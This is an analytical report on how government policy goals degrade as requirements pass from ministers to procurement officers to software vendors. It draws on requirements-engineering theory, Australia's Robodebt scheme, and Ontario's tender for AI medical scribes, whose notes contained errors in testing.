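# How intended goals degrade as AI requirements pass from policymakers to vendors to engineers

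## The chain from policy to code, and what counts as losing the goal

Governments use computer systems to decide, or to help officials decide, who receives a benefit, who owes child support and which travellers may board an aircraft. Some apply rules that programmers wrote, while others use machine learning, in which a program learns from past cases how to sort new ones. In both cases, officials turn a minister's aim into a project, buyers turn the project into a contract, and a company's engineers turn the contract into software. Each group restates the aim in the terms of its own trade, and the finished system can do something that nobody in government chose.

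Two fields study how this happens. Requirements engineering, a branch of software engineering, is about how to find out what a system is for and write that down precisely enough to build it. Administrative law governs who may make a rule and by what procedure. In the 2000s, some administrative law scholars noticed that programmers were making rules without meaning to.

### Who holds the aim, and what they pass on

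The chain begins with a policy aim, which is what the policymaker wants to be true in the world, put in ordinary or legal language. The policymaker is the principal, the person on whose behalf everyone further down acts. *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), describes the usual route. Policy officials and politicians write a policy paper and send drafting instructions to lawyers, who turn the policy into a bill. Once it is law, agencies write operational guides and business rules (the law restated as steps for staff or software to follow), and technologists express those in code.

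Even after a law passes, an agency needs a mandate to pay for a computer system. A mandate is an approved decision directing the agency to carry out the project, with a budget and limits. Senior officials usually obtain one by writing a business case. In the United Kingdom, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, sets a spending limit for each department and scrutinises any project that exceeds it, under its *Treasury Approvals Process guidance*.

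Procurement officers then publish a tender, a public invitation to bid that contains the requirements and the scoring rules. After the bidding, they sign a contract with the vendor, the outside organisation that will supply the system. The Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance*, written for British public bodies, places the problem statement and the specification at the publication stage, before a supplier is chosen.

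The vendor's analysts write the technical specification, and its programmers or data scientists produce the code or the trained model. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), a study of automated decisions in US agencies, found that private vendors typically build these systems, often with help from government IT staff. Thirty-eight states had hired contractors to build and oversee systems for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and twenty of those states had hired the same company. A company that serves so many programmes can hardly employ a policy specialist for each.

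Caseworkers and the public are last in the chain. The policy reaches them as a screen, a staff guide or a letter, and a design choice can still change who gets help. According to Citron, Florida in 2005 accepted benefit applications only through an online form whose menu had no entry for a relative applying on a child's behalf. State law entitled those relatives to apply, but the form gave them no way to do so, and staff could not override it.

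Each transfer along this route is a handoff. Mohun and Roberts observe that the stages can run almost independently, and that lawyers, policy analysts and technologists lack a shared vocabulary. People often build an interpretation straight into a workflow or a calculation without saying that it is an interpretation.

### Testing a specification against its requirement

Showing that a goal was lost at a handoff requires a way to compare two statements written in different languages. The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson provided one in their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. Zave says their framework makes it possible to determine exactly what it means to complete the work on requirements.

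The framework separates the machine, meaning the computer and its software, from the part of the world in which people will judge its effects. A requirement, R, is a condition in the world that the system should bring about or respect. A specification, S, describes what the system itself must do, precisely enough to build and test against, and it may mention only things that the machine can sense or control. Domain knowledge, K, covers what is true of the world whatever the machine does. The test is:

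K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from K and S by deduction, with no further facts about the world.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as an example. The customer requires the car to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button. The machine cannot observe the car's position directly, but it can switch a motor and read a sensor. Two facts about the lift make it possible to specify the software in those terms. The sensor at a floor turns on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. So the specification can be "run the motor upwards until the sensor turns on, then switch it off", and the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the car is replaced with one that coasts for 20 inches, the same software will stop it about a foot too high, even though the software has no fault.

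Real systems have failed this way. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, cites a serious incident involving an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in the rain. The braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving along the runway, which is false when the wheels skid on a film of water.

On Jackson's account, a good specification lets programmers reason about their software without mentioning the customer's requirement. This division of labour is efficient, but it means a programmer can implement the specification perfectly without knowing what the software is for, and so has little chance of noticing if the domain assumptions (K) are wrong.

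An invented heating grant shows the same failure in a benefits office:

- R: by 1 December, every household with a child under five and an income below £1,500 a month has received £200.
- S: on 1 November, for each child under five on the child benefit register, read the income recorded for the registered address. If it is below £1,500 a month, order a payment of £200 to that household.
- K: every child under five is on the register and lives at the registered address, the recorded incomes are correct, and payments arrive within 30 days.

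If K holds, R follows. Suppose that a three-year-old moved in with his grandmother in June and nobody updated the register. On 1 November the program reads his mother's address, finds an income of £1,900 and orders no grant, although the grandmother lives on £1,100 a month. The program did exactly what S prescribes, so it will pass verification, the check that a system meets its specification. Only validation, the check that a system serves the original aim, could reveal the error, and it requires somebody to find out where the children actually live.

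*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three repairs for such a failure: change S, restate R, or spell out K. The agency could change S by letting carers report a child's address. It could restate R by declaring that the grant goes only to registered addresses. Or it could spell out K by acknowledging that the system works only where the register is up to date, and handle other families by hand. Restating R may well be the cheapest repair, but it changes who is entitled to money, and a vendor should not make that decision.

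The test also applies further up the chain. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) place a goal above the requirements and ask whether the requirements entail it. If the minister's goal is that no small child lives in a cold home, a £200 payment achieves it only if £200 buys enough heat and the family spends the money on heat. Each handoff adds assumptions, any of which may be false.

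This matters for a proposal that several governments are trying out, which is to publish an official machine-readable version of the law alongside the text. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) says this "eliminates the translation gap between legal text and practical application". Six years earlier, Mohun and Roberts made the more careful claim that it would make ambiguity visible to people who could decide what to do about it. The heating grant example fits their view better. An official S would spare every agency and company its own reading of the law, but the register would still not show the address where the boy lives.

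### Degradation, refinement and bad policy

A computer can't run a statute as written, so somebody has to add detail. Mohun and Roberts repeat an example from Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter in Jersey. New South Wales had a grant for parents of children aged four and a half to eighteen. Half a year is 182.5 days, so software that counts by the clock would have a child born at 7 a.m. reach the half-year at 7 p.m. Somebody must choose whether to count hours, days or months. Such a choice is a refinement if it adds needed detail and stays faithful to the aim, or if someone with authority approved it.

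Degradation is a change at a handoff that makes the later version less faithful to the aim and that nobody with authority decided on. It rarely involves bad intent. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), programmers who embedded wrong rules in US benefits systems, as happened in Colorado, did so "more often by mistake or inattention". Degradation can also start with frontline officials. Citron points out that they improvise where a policy is vague or contradicts itself, and that a system may then automate the improvisation.

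A harsh or foolish policy does not count as a lost goal if the software implements it faithfully. If parliament limits the heating grant to homes with electric heating, and the software refuses families with gas boilers, those families have a complaint against parliament. A programmer who quietly approved them would be degrading the policy, even if they did it out of kindness.

It is harder to tell whether a goal has degraded when technical staff influence a policy before anyone has settled it. Citron reports that IT specialists in Massachusetts dissuaded agency decision-makers from benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. People with authority made the decision, so by the definition above nothing degraded. But they may not have understood what they were giving up, and approval should count for little when the person giving it didn't understand the change.

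Degradation takes five main forms. The examples are invented.

- Omission drops part of the aim. The law exempts foster families from the income limit, and the specification never mentions foster families.
- Substitution of a proxy puts a measurable quantity in place of the thing that matters. The minister wants warm homes, and the contract pays the vendor by the number of grants issued.
- Narrowing of discretion turns a person's judgement into a fixed rule. Caseworkers may help any family "in hardship", and the program defines hardship as less than £100 in the bank.
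- Unauthorised addition brings in a condition that the aim does not contain. A programmer blocks second claims from one address to prevent fraud, and shuts out families who share a house.
- Loss of the reason leaves a requirement in place after everyone has forgotten its purpose. Officials chose 1 November so that the money would arrive before the frost, and ten years later a new team, finding no explanation on file, moves the payment run to January.

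The US food stamp rules show why a programmer might be tempted to leave out exceptions. As Citron describes them, they limit unemployed adults without children to three months of support, with six exceptions that refer to other exceptions, which refer to still more. A program that includes only the three-month limit is simpler, but it applies a different rule from the one in the law. Citron's example of lost discretion comes from Medicaid. When a medical provider bills for twelve services under a policy that generally covers ten, some state systems pay for ten without determining whether exceptional circumstances would justify all twelve. The provider can have that discretion exercised only by asking for a review afterwards.

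To prevent unauthorised additions, a checklist published by InformIT advises managers to train developers "not to make requirements decisions and not to gold plate", meaning not to add features that nobody asked for. It also recommends documenting the rationale for each requirement. Without that record, the rationale can be lost. Mohun and Roberts explain that many governments run benefits payments on decades-old systems, and that the people who understood why the software calculates as it does may have left. Losing the reason is probably the most damaging of the five in the long run, because without it nobody can tell whether any other change was faithful to the original goal.

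### Tracing one requirement

Traceability means being able to follow each requirement back to its source and reason, and forward to the code and tests. *The Teal Book*, the UK government's current guide to running projects, gives traceability management a chapter of its own. A rough version needs no special tools. An auditor picks one requirement, copies its exact wording from the document at each link and sets the versions next to each other. For every change in the wording, the auditor then looks for the person who decided it and for a record of the decision. For the heating grant the result might look like this:

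| Link and holder | Wording | What changed | Who decided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy aim (minister) | No small child should live in a cold home because the family is poor. | – | The minister |
| Mandate (senior officials) | Pay £200 by 1 December to each household where a child under five lives and income is below £1,500 a month. | "Cold home" became a cash grant with an age and an income limit. | The minister, who signed the business case |
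| Tender and contract (procurement officers) | Use the child benefit register to find eligible households and pay them by 1 December. Staff may correct an address. | "Lives" became "is registered". | Nobody. An officer reused a clause from an older contract. |
| Technical specification (vendor's analyst) | For each child under five on the register, read the income at the registered address. If it is below £1,500, order £200. | Staff can no longer correct an address. | The analyst, to save building a screen |
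| Code (vendor's programmer) | As specified, but skip any household whose bank account appears in another claim. | A fraud check appeared. | The programmer |
| Daily use (caseworkers) | "If the system shows no payment, the household does not qualify." | The register, once a means of finding children, became the definition of who qualifies. | The author of the staff guide, who had only the screens to go by |

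Only the change in the mandate was made by someone with the authority to make it. No one in the chain set out to exclude the grandmother, but she lost her grant when "lives" became "is registered". That proxy looked harmless while staff could still correct an address. The analyst's decision removed that option, and under the staff guide, a gap in the data then counted as her having no right to the grant.

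Where the entry in the last column is "nobody", someone should compare the wording with the aim. This doesn't prove degradation, since detail that nobody approved can still be faithful. The assumptions should be checked too. Van Lamsweerde recommends keeping the links between specifications and the assumptions behind them, so that engineers can find every specification that has to change when an assumption stops holding.

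### When the specification is an objective

In machine learning, much of the specification is a number. Data scientists choose an objective function, the quantity that training maximises or minimises, and a computer adjusts the model until it scores well on past data. The specification problem in AI is that a system pursues the objective it was given, which may not be the one its makers meant. Suppose the heating agency wants to send advisers to the coldest homes, and the vendor trains a model to predict unpaid energy bills. Families who sit in the cold to avoid debt have no unpaid bills, so a model that predicts arrears perfectly will put them at the bottom of the list. More data and better training will not move them up. (Economists meet a similar difficulty in incomplete contracts, which cannot provide for every case in advance.)

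Bennaceur and colleagues argue that machine learning weakens both premises of the K, S, R test. S is often underspecified, because the behaviour comes from data, and K is often implicit. They tested an automated braking system in a driving simulator, varying the pedestrians and the weather, and found scenarios in which the car failed to brake properly. Some involved children who appeared small to the detector, and there was no written rule about small pedestrians that a reviewer could have removed.

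Much of the public record on lost goals concerns older, rule-based automation, and this report uses it because the documents can be inspected. Anyone can read the statute, and auditors or courts that have obtained the coded rules can compare the two line by line. Even then, the view is partial. Citron found, for example, that the Texas benefits system kept no record of the facts and law behind each step of a decision.

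For learned systems, the documentation is often missing altogether. In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who filed open-records requests about six algorithmic programs used by 42 agencies in 23 US states. One jurisdiction supplied its algorithm and details of its development. Most of the government bodies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to address or how to measure success, so nobody could fill in even the top row of a trace table.

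Learned systems are beginning to do work that rule-based programs used to do. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, describes understaffed US state agencies experimenting with AI for benefits administration. One agency claims that its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". If that is accurate, nobody wrote the rules down for the system, and an auditor would have to infer what it learned from its decisions before comparing it with the law.

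## Turning a policy aim into a project mandate

Once ministers have approved a mandate, the agency works to the approved document, such as a business case in Britain or a New Policy Proposal in Australia. Savings, costs and dates tend to stay in the document because finance officials have to agree the figures and will ask about them again. Legal doubts, exceptions and reasons are more likely to be dropped, because they take up space and can delay approval, and often nobody has the job of defending them.

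Policymakers sometimes have very little space to describe a project. In March 2015, Australia's social services minister sent the cabinet's spending committee 51 proposals for a single budget. The prime minister's department wanted one of them, "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments", cut to three pages and a checklist. That proposal contained the scheme later known as Robodebt, through which the government claimed debts from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis.

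### How averaging creates a debt

Under Australia's Social Security Act, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) explains that the aim was to support people in the periods when they needed it. But the tax office held only what employers had paid each person over a longer period, often a whole year. When that total didn't match what someone had reported, the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, could have an officer investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, requiring pay details from the employer. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

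Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. A letter told people to go online and explain the mismatch. If they didn't respond, or confirmed the tax office's total, the program divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as their income for each one.

Under a simplified benefit rule, a recipient can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. Someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and lives on benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports no income while on benefit and receives the full payment. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year.

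- Assumed income per fortnight: $13,000 ÷ 26 = $500
- Assumed overpayment per fortnight on benefit: ($500 − $150) × 50% = $175
- Debt: 13 × $175 = $2,275

She owes nothing. The scheme also added a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring her bill to $2,502.50.

If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the program would have assigned $1,000 to each working fortnight and nothing to the others, and no debt would have appeared. But employers didn't have to give a period more precise than the financial year. In the terms of Zave and Jackson's test, the domain assumption was that people earn the same amount in every fortnight of the period their employer names. That is false for many people who move in and out of work, and they are the people most likely to need benefits for part of a year. (Michigan's unemployment agency automated a similar formula.)

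In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so officials had good reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

### How the legal warning disappeared

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, follows the drafting almost hour by hour. Of the two departments involved, Human Services designed the scheme and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind it.

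On 7 November 2014, policy officials at Social Services advised colleagues that averaging did not accord with the legislation, and that they couldn't see how anyone would defend the resulting debts in a tribunal or court. On 18 December, a departmental lawyer added a one-sentence warning that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody passed either warning on to Human Services before Christmas. Officials there had already written a first draft of the proposal and answered "no" on its checklist when asked whether it required legislation. The investigators found no evidence that those officials had consulted a lawyer about that answer.

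Four versions of the proposal show what happened next:

| Version | Method | Legal position | Scale and gross savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, December 2014 | May "smooth" income over the time of employment | Departmental policy must change; no legislation required | 866,857 reviews; savings left blank |
| Draft ministerial brief, 15 January 2015 | Will "smooth" income | Policy must change, and possibly legislation | 866,857 reviews; $1.2 billion |
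| Executive Minute to the minister, 12 February | Uses tax office data; averaging no longer named | Policy may have to change; Social Services advises that legislation must | 866,857 reviews; $1.2 billion |
| Proposal to cabinet, March | No change in how officials assess income | No legislation required | 866,857 reviews; $1.1 billion |

Scott Morrison took over as minister on 23 December 2014 and asked Human Services for ways to protect the integrity of welfare spending, particularly against fraud. On 20 January Social Services sent Human Services its objections in writing. Two days later Andrew Whitecross, a Social Services branch manager, told Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager developing the proposal, that averaging alone could not show that anyone had been overpaid. By Whitecross's account, Withnell did not dispute this, but replied that his department lacked the resources to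 collect better evidence and would not reach $1.2 billion if it excluded the doubtful cases. That afternoon Withnell removed every mention of averaging and of the need for legislation from the part of the brief that described the scheme.

Social Services got the legal warning put back, but in milder words than its officials had first drafted. Withnell suggested either changing "would" to "may" or presenting the warning as Social Services' opinion, and his superior chose the second. Morrison received it on page 10 of the Executive Minute, as advice from Social Services. He signed the minute on 20 February, agreeing that officials should develop the proposal and that the two departments should keep working on the changes to policy and legislation.

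About five days later, according to Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, her counterpart at Human Services told her that Morrison wanted to go ahead without new legislation. Wilson replied that, in that case, the way of calculating income could not change. On the morning of 27 February, Withnell told two Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not use averaging to calculate debts. He then had the draft altered. The new version replaced a description of tax office income as "equally distributed over the duration of employment" with an assurance that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed", but the scheme still relied on averaging.

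Officials still had chances to catch the problem. On 4 March a Social Services lawyer advised that the package would need at least some legislation, and the next morning a colleague emailed Human Services that the proposal had to mention this. An official there acknowledged the email, but nobody added the warning. Another message took three days to reach the right person, who had no access to the secure email system, and a third seems never to have arrived. Wilson, who had not seen the new legal advice, read the assurance about income and concluded that Human Services had given way. The cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

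The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the scheme had fundamentally changed. The figures support that judgement. Human Services had told colleagues in November that it could review about 30,000 cases a year by the traditional method, so 866,857 reviews would take nearly 29 years. An attentive reader of the cabinet proposal could have asked how the department planned to complete that many without changing how it assessed income.

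The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials. It made a similar finding against Wilson for misleading the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services. It referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

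### Four years of false debts

In September 2016 the online system expanded from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By Christmas newspapers were reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong. The Royal Commission considers that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017. Instead, Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", and the Ombudsman accepted the departments' account. When tribunal members set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them, Human Services corrected those cases but continued with the rest.

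The scheme ended after two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the responsible minister announced that the government would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at at least $1.763 billion, of which the government had collected about $751 million from some 381,000 people. The government refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. The first settlement of the class action, in 2021, added about $112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and the claimants reopened the case. The parties signed a second settlement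 in September 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation, with the rest for legal and administrative costs. It also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, and the total cost to the government is above $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Ministers had expected the whole package to save $1.7 billion over five years.

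### Were the savings the real aim?

On one reading of the case, ministers had a sound aim, to recover money that people had received in error, and officials corrupted it on the way to cabinet. On the other reading, nothing was lost, because ministers wanted savings and their officials found some.

Much evidence supports the second reading. Reducing debt was one of the government's declared priorities. Morrison had promised in an interview to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and senior officials at Human Services noticed. During a call about the draft, Marise Payne, the minister in charge of Human Services, wrote a note asking what they could do without legislating. The method and the legal position changed repeatedly between drafts, while the number of reviews stayed exactly the same. When Whitecross explained why many of the debts would be false, Withnell's answer was partly about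 the savings target. Ministers defended the scheme through 2017, while newspapers were reporting its errors.

However, Morrison's request concerned integrity and fraud, and the document he signed provided for work on legislation. Nobody has produced an instruction to collect money that people did not owe. It is also hard to believe that Withnell would have needed to mislead Social Services if everyone with authority had already agreed to ignore the law.

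The evidence best fits a mandate with two requirements. Officials had to save about a billion dollars, and they had to assess income by the fortnight, which nobody needed to write down because it was already law. Ministers had the authority to set the savings target, but only parliament could remove the fortnightly requirement. The savings target was therefore authentic, but the mandate still degraded because officials dropped a legal limit that neither they nor the minister could waive. Unlike in most cases, someone did this knowingly. A numerical target will often override a limit that has no number attached. When England replaced its school exams in 2020, for instance, the regulator kept the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years, to the detriment of individual pupils.

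Morrison's part in the decision is less certain. In words that Beach quotes from the Royal Commission, he described his approach to the public service as "having set the policy direction, expect them to get on and deliver it". The Royal Commission concluded that he knew the scheme still involved averaging, and that he allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal warning had disappeared. If so, he is partly responsible for the change. The other ministers on the committee could not have learned of the change from the three pages they had.

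### When the aim is vague on purpose

Political scientists have a more general objection to talk of lost goals, which is that there may be no single goal for an agency to preserve. *Implementation and Ambiguity* (Baier, March and Sætren, 1986) argues that policymakers often win support for a policy by leaving it unclear. People who want different things can vote for the same words, and each group expects its own interpretation to prevail. What looks like a failure to carry out the policy may then be the original disagreement continuing. *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (Matland, 1995) adds that clearer goals can cause more conflict, since people discover what they stand to lose, and that demanding clarity may block a policy that would have done some good.

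The phrase "welfare integrity" can mean catching fraud, correcting honest mistakes or spending less, and a minister who cared about only one of these could support a package that promised all three.

A vague aim still excludes some outcomes, which partly answers the objection. Supporters of welfare integrity might disagree about whether to pursue a $50 overpayment from five years ago, but hardly any would have said they wanted to bill people who had been paid correctly. An auditor can check whether a system stays within what every member of the coalition could accept without first deciding which of them was right.

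Software also can't apply a vague word like "hardship" until someone chooses a threshold for it, and whoever does so settles the politicians' argument for them. The agency can take the choice back to the ministers, or automate the part they agree on and leave the rest to caseworkers. Either option takes time, and going back to the ministers may break up the coalition. But if ministers would withdraw their support on learning what the system will do, they arguably never authorised it.

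The objection holds where the members of a coalition wanted incompatible things and recorded no common limit. An auditor then has no basis for calling one interpretation faithful and another degraded, and can only report who made the choice. Robodebt was easier to judge because the rule about fortnightly income and the assurance that nothing would change were both precise. According to the Royal Commission, a bill to legalise averaging retrospectively would certainly have met opposition in parliament and among the public. The government avoided that opposition because the wording of the cabinet proposal concealed the need for a bill.

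### What an auditor can look for

Most warning signs at this step appear only in the drafts and the correspondence around them. Several correspond to changes that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended.

- A warning appears in one version and is absent from the next, and no one has recorded why. The final Robodebt proposal, read alone, gave no hint that a warning had ever existed.
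- The method has supposedly changed, but the number of cases is identical and the savings have barely moved.
- The legal advice answers a different question. In January 2015 Human Services' lawyers replied to three questions about online notices and automatic assessments, none of which asked whether averaging was lawful. In March the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own legal service, advised that the spending needed no new legislation, which had no bearing on the debts. The Royal Commission wants every proposal to state whether it needs new law to operate lawfully, separately from any law to authorise the spending, and wants the advice itself to travel with the proposal.
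- Someone has stopped a request for advice or left the answer in draft. On 22 January 2015 a Human Services director held back a question to the lawyers about averaging because he thought the department was "very safe". In 2018 outside solicitors wrote a draft advice that averaging was impermissible, and nobody had it finalised. Under the recommendations, officials would have three months to finalise a draft or record their reasons for not doing so.
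- The savings rest on assumptions without a source. Robodebt's planners seem to have taken hundreds of thousands of mismatches to mean hundreds of thousands of debts, although a mismatch need not be an overpayment and earlier reviews had probably recovered most of the money. The finance department should receive the assumptions and the data behind them along with the total.
- The decisive instruction exists only in people's memories. Wilson learned in a phone call and a meeting that the minister wanted to avoid legislation, and ten years later investigators had to rely on her recollection of both.

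## Writing the tender and scoring the bids

Procurement officers have to turn a mandate into criteria that bidders can answer and evaluators can mark. Some criteria are mandatory, and a bidder that fails even one is disqualified. *Evaluation Criteria*, Public Services and Procurement Canada's template for government buyers, therefore advises keeping mandatory criteria to a minimum. The rest are scored, each worth a number of points that the officers fix in advance. As a result, much of what the policymaker wanted ends up among the scored criteria, where it competes for points with everything else the government would like from a supplier.

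### Weights as exchange rates

Evaluators usually add the points up. If a criterion carries w points and a bid earns a share s of them, from 0 to 1, the bid's total is:

Score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The agency then buys from the highest scorer, or approves every bidder above a pass mark. The scoring formula is therefore an objective function for choosing a vendor. A quality that earns no points cannot affect the result, however much the minister cares about it. Bidders who read the formula will put their effort where points are easiest to get.

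The weights also set the rate at which one quality trades for another. Carleton University gives its buyers a worked example in which price counts for 90 points and being an Ontario business for 10. A local firm bids $27,500 and an outside firm bids $25,000. The outside firm is cheaper, so it gets all 90 points for price. The local firm gets 90 × (25,000 ÷ 27,500) = 81.8 points for price and 10 for its location, so it wins by 91.8 to 90. The two would tie if the local firm bid $28,125, which is 12.5 per cent more than the outside firm. A buyer has to do the algebra to find that limit.

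### Ontario's medical scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Ontario's Ministry of Health started and partly funded a programme to bring scribes to doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists. Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, ran the tender and drew up a list of approved vendors that clinics may buy from. According to *Tender-20123*, the agency's page for prospective buyers, the purpose was to reduce paperwork so that practitioners could focus on their patients.

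The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) describes a two-stage tender. Vendors first declared that their own systems met the mandatory conditions. Evaluators then scored them out of 530 points, and a place on the list required at least 371 (70 per cent).

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
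|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Security controls and reports | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Business, including training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |

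The points for presence in Ontario depended on factors such as a vendor's headquarters, ownership and local partnerships. A vendor could earn 53 points by signing Supply Ontario's contract without asking for changes, over two and a half times what it could earn for accurate notes.

A bidder that scored zero for accuracy lost at most 20 points, or about 4 per cent of the total, and could make up the loss with 12.6 per cent of the 159 points for local presence. No criterion in the second stage had a minimum, so a bidder could score zero for accuracy, bias controls and security together and still reach 407 points, 36 above the pass mark of 371. A bidder with no presence in Ontario could reach the pass mark only with full marks for everything else.

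The preference for local firms may have come from a separate government policy. Supply Ontario's *Building Ontario Businesses Initiative* (2024), a guide, tells public buyers to "apply weighted domestic criteria", and the Government of Ontario's current procurement rules repeat the instruction. No published document links that policy to the 159 points, and other Ontario buyers have assigned fewer points. For example, Humber's *Invitational Procurement Evaluation Form* (2024), a template from a public college, gives the same initiative 25 points out of 100.

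A government can legitimately want both local jobs and accurate medical notes, but this health tender gave local jobs eight times as much weight as accuracy. Supply Ontario designed the process in consultation with the ministry and two health agencies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, and the audit does not record who proposed the weights or why. The intended goal did not degrade at this handoff if someone with authority over the programme understood and approved that ratio. But if the officers just combined two policies in one scoresheet, the health goal lost most of its influence on the scores without anyone deciding that it should.

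### Two recordings and a set of declarations

For the accuracy test, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged the notes that came back. The Auditor General of Ontario went through their comments and found errors in the notes of all 20 approved vendors:

- Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
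- Nine made things up. Some added blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and some notes stated that there were "no masses found" although the recording contained nothing about masses.
- Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one consultation, and six did so in both.

Two consultations are too few to estimate how often a scribe makes errors in a clinic. The results may also overstate how well the systems perform, because vendors produced the notes on their own premises with no evaluator watching. The vendors signed a statement that nobody had edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best attempt.

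To reach the second stage, every vendor had declared that its scribe could generate comprehensive notes. The evaluators now had evidence that many of those declarations were wrong, but under the rules it could only reduce a score that hardly mattered. The requirement that notes contain what the patient said had become a requirement that vendors declare the notes would.

Security and privacy requirements were weakened in the same way. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied no independent audit report or security certificate, and five supplied no assessment of threats and privacy risks. The tender allowed bidders to give a date by which they would provide these documents, and all 20 declared that they had them. When a vendor sent an audit report, evaluators checked whether it arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI. They also took the vendors'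 word that patient data stayed in Canada.

A scribe may misunderstand patients with some accents. The tender asked vendors to describe how they guarded against such bias, but not to provide test results. Yet Supply Ontario tells buyers that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". A clinic reading this would reasonably assume that every company on the list, which has since grown to 29, had one.

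### The replies

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said the errors had arisen only in testing. Shelley Spence, the Auditor General, answered that scribes were already in use and that she had asked her own doctor to check the transcript of her visit. CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* also reports Crawford's statement that doctors who use scribes save five to seven hours a week. CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments 'hallucinated' in testing* reports his statement that doctors make any final decision about medication.

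He is right that the audit contains no evidence of harm to a patient. But testing before approval is meant to keep bad products off the list, and here the products with the errors were approved. His figure for time saved is also somewhat high. Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* cites a study of five US academic medical centres that found a saving of 16 minutes for every eight hours of patient care, or about 80 minutes in a 40-hour week.

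Will Falk, a health consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), objects that the tests date from 2024 and that newer systems are better. That is a good reason not to judge doctors' current scribes by the error counts. But the scoring formula is still flawed, because it would give a newer and more accurate scribe almost no advantage over an old one.

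Doctors can also choose among the approved products or buy something else, so a weak tender need not lead to a weak purchase. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes, reply in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that physicians had been assured that approved scribes met provincial requirements. They consider the reliance on vendors' own statements a more important finding than the errors, and they want independent checks in place before Supply Ontario begins the tender for its next large health project, a province-wide medical record system for primary care.

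### Minimum scores and weighted sums

The Auditor General recommended heavier weights for security, privacy, bias and accuracy, and a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario accepted the minimum scores but rejected the heavier weights, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together already emphasized these areas enough. That argument would be good if somebody had verified that bidders met the mandatory conditions, because a tender can safely give few points to accuracy when every bidder has already proved that its notes are accurate.

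A weighted sum lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which is often sensible. A scribe with excellent notes and a clumsy menu should be able to beat one with mediocre notes and a good menu. A weighted sum also gives bidders a reason to do better than the minimum, and it doesn't eliminate an otherwise strong company over a small lapse.

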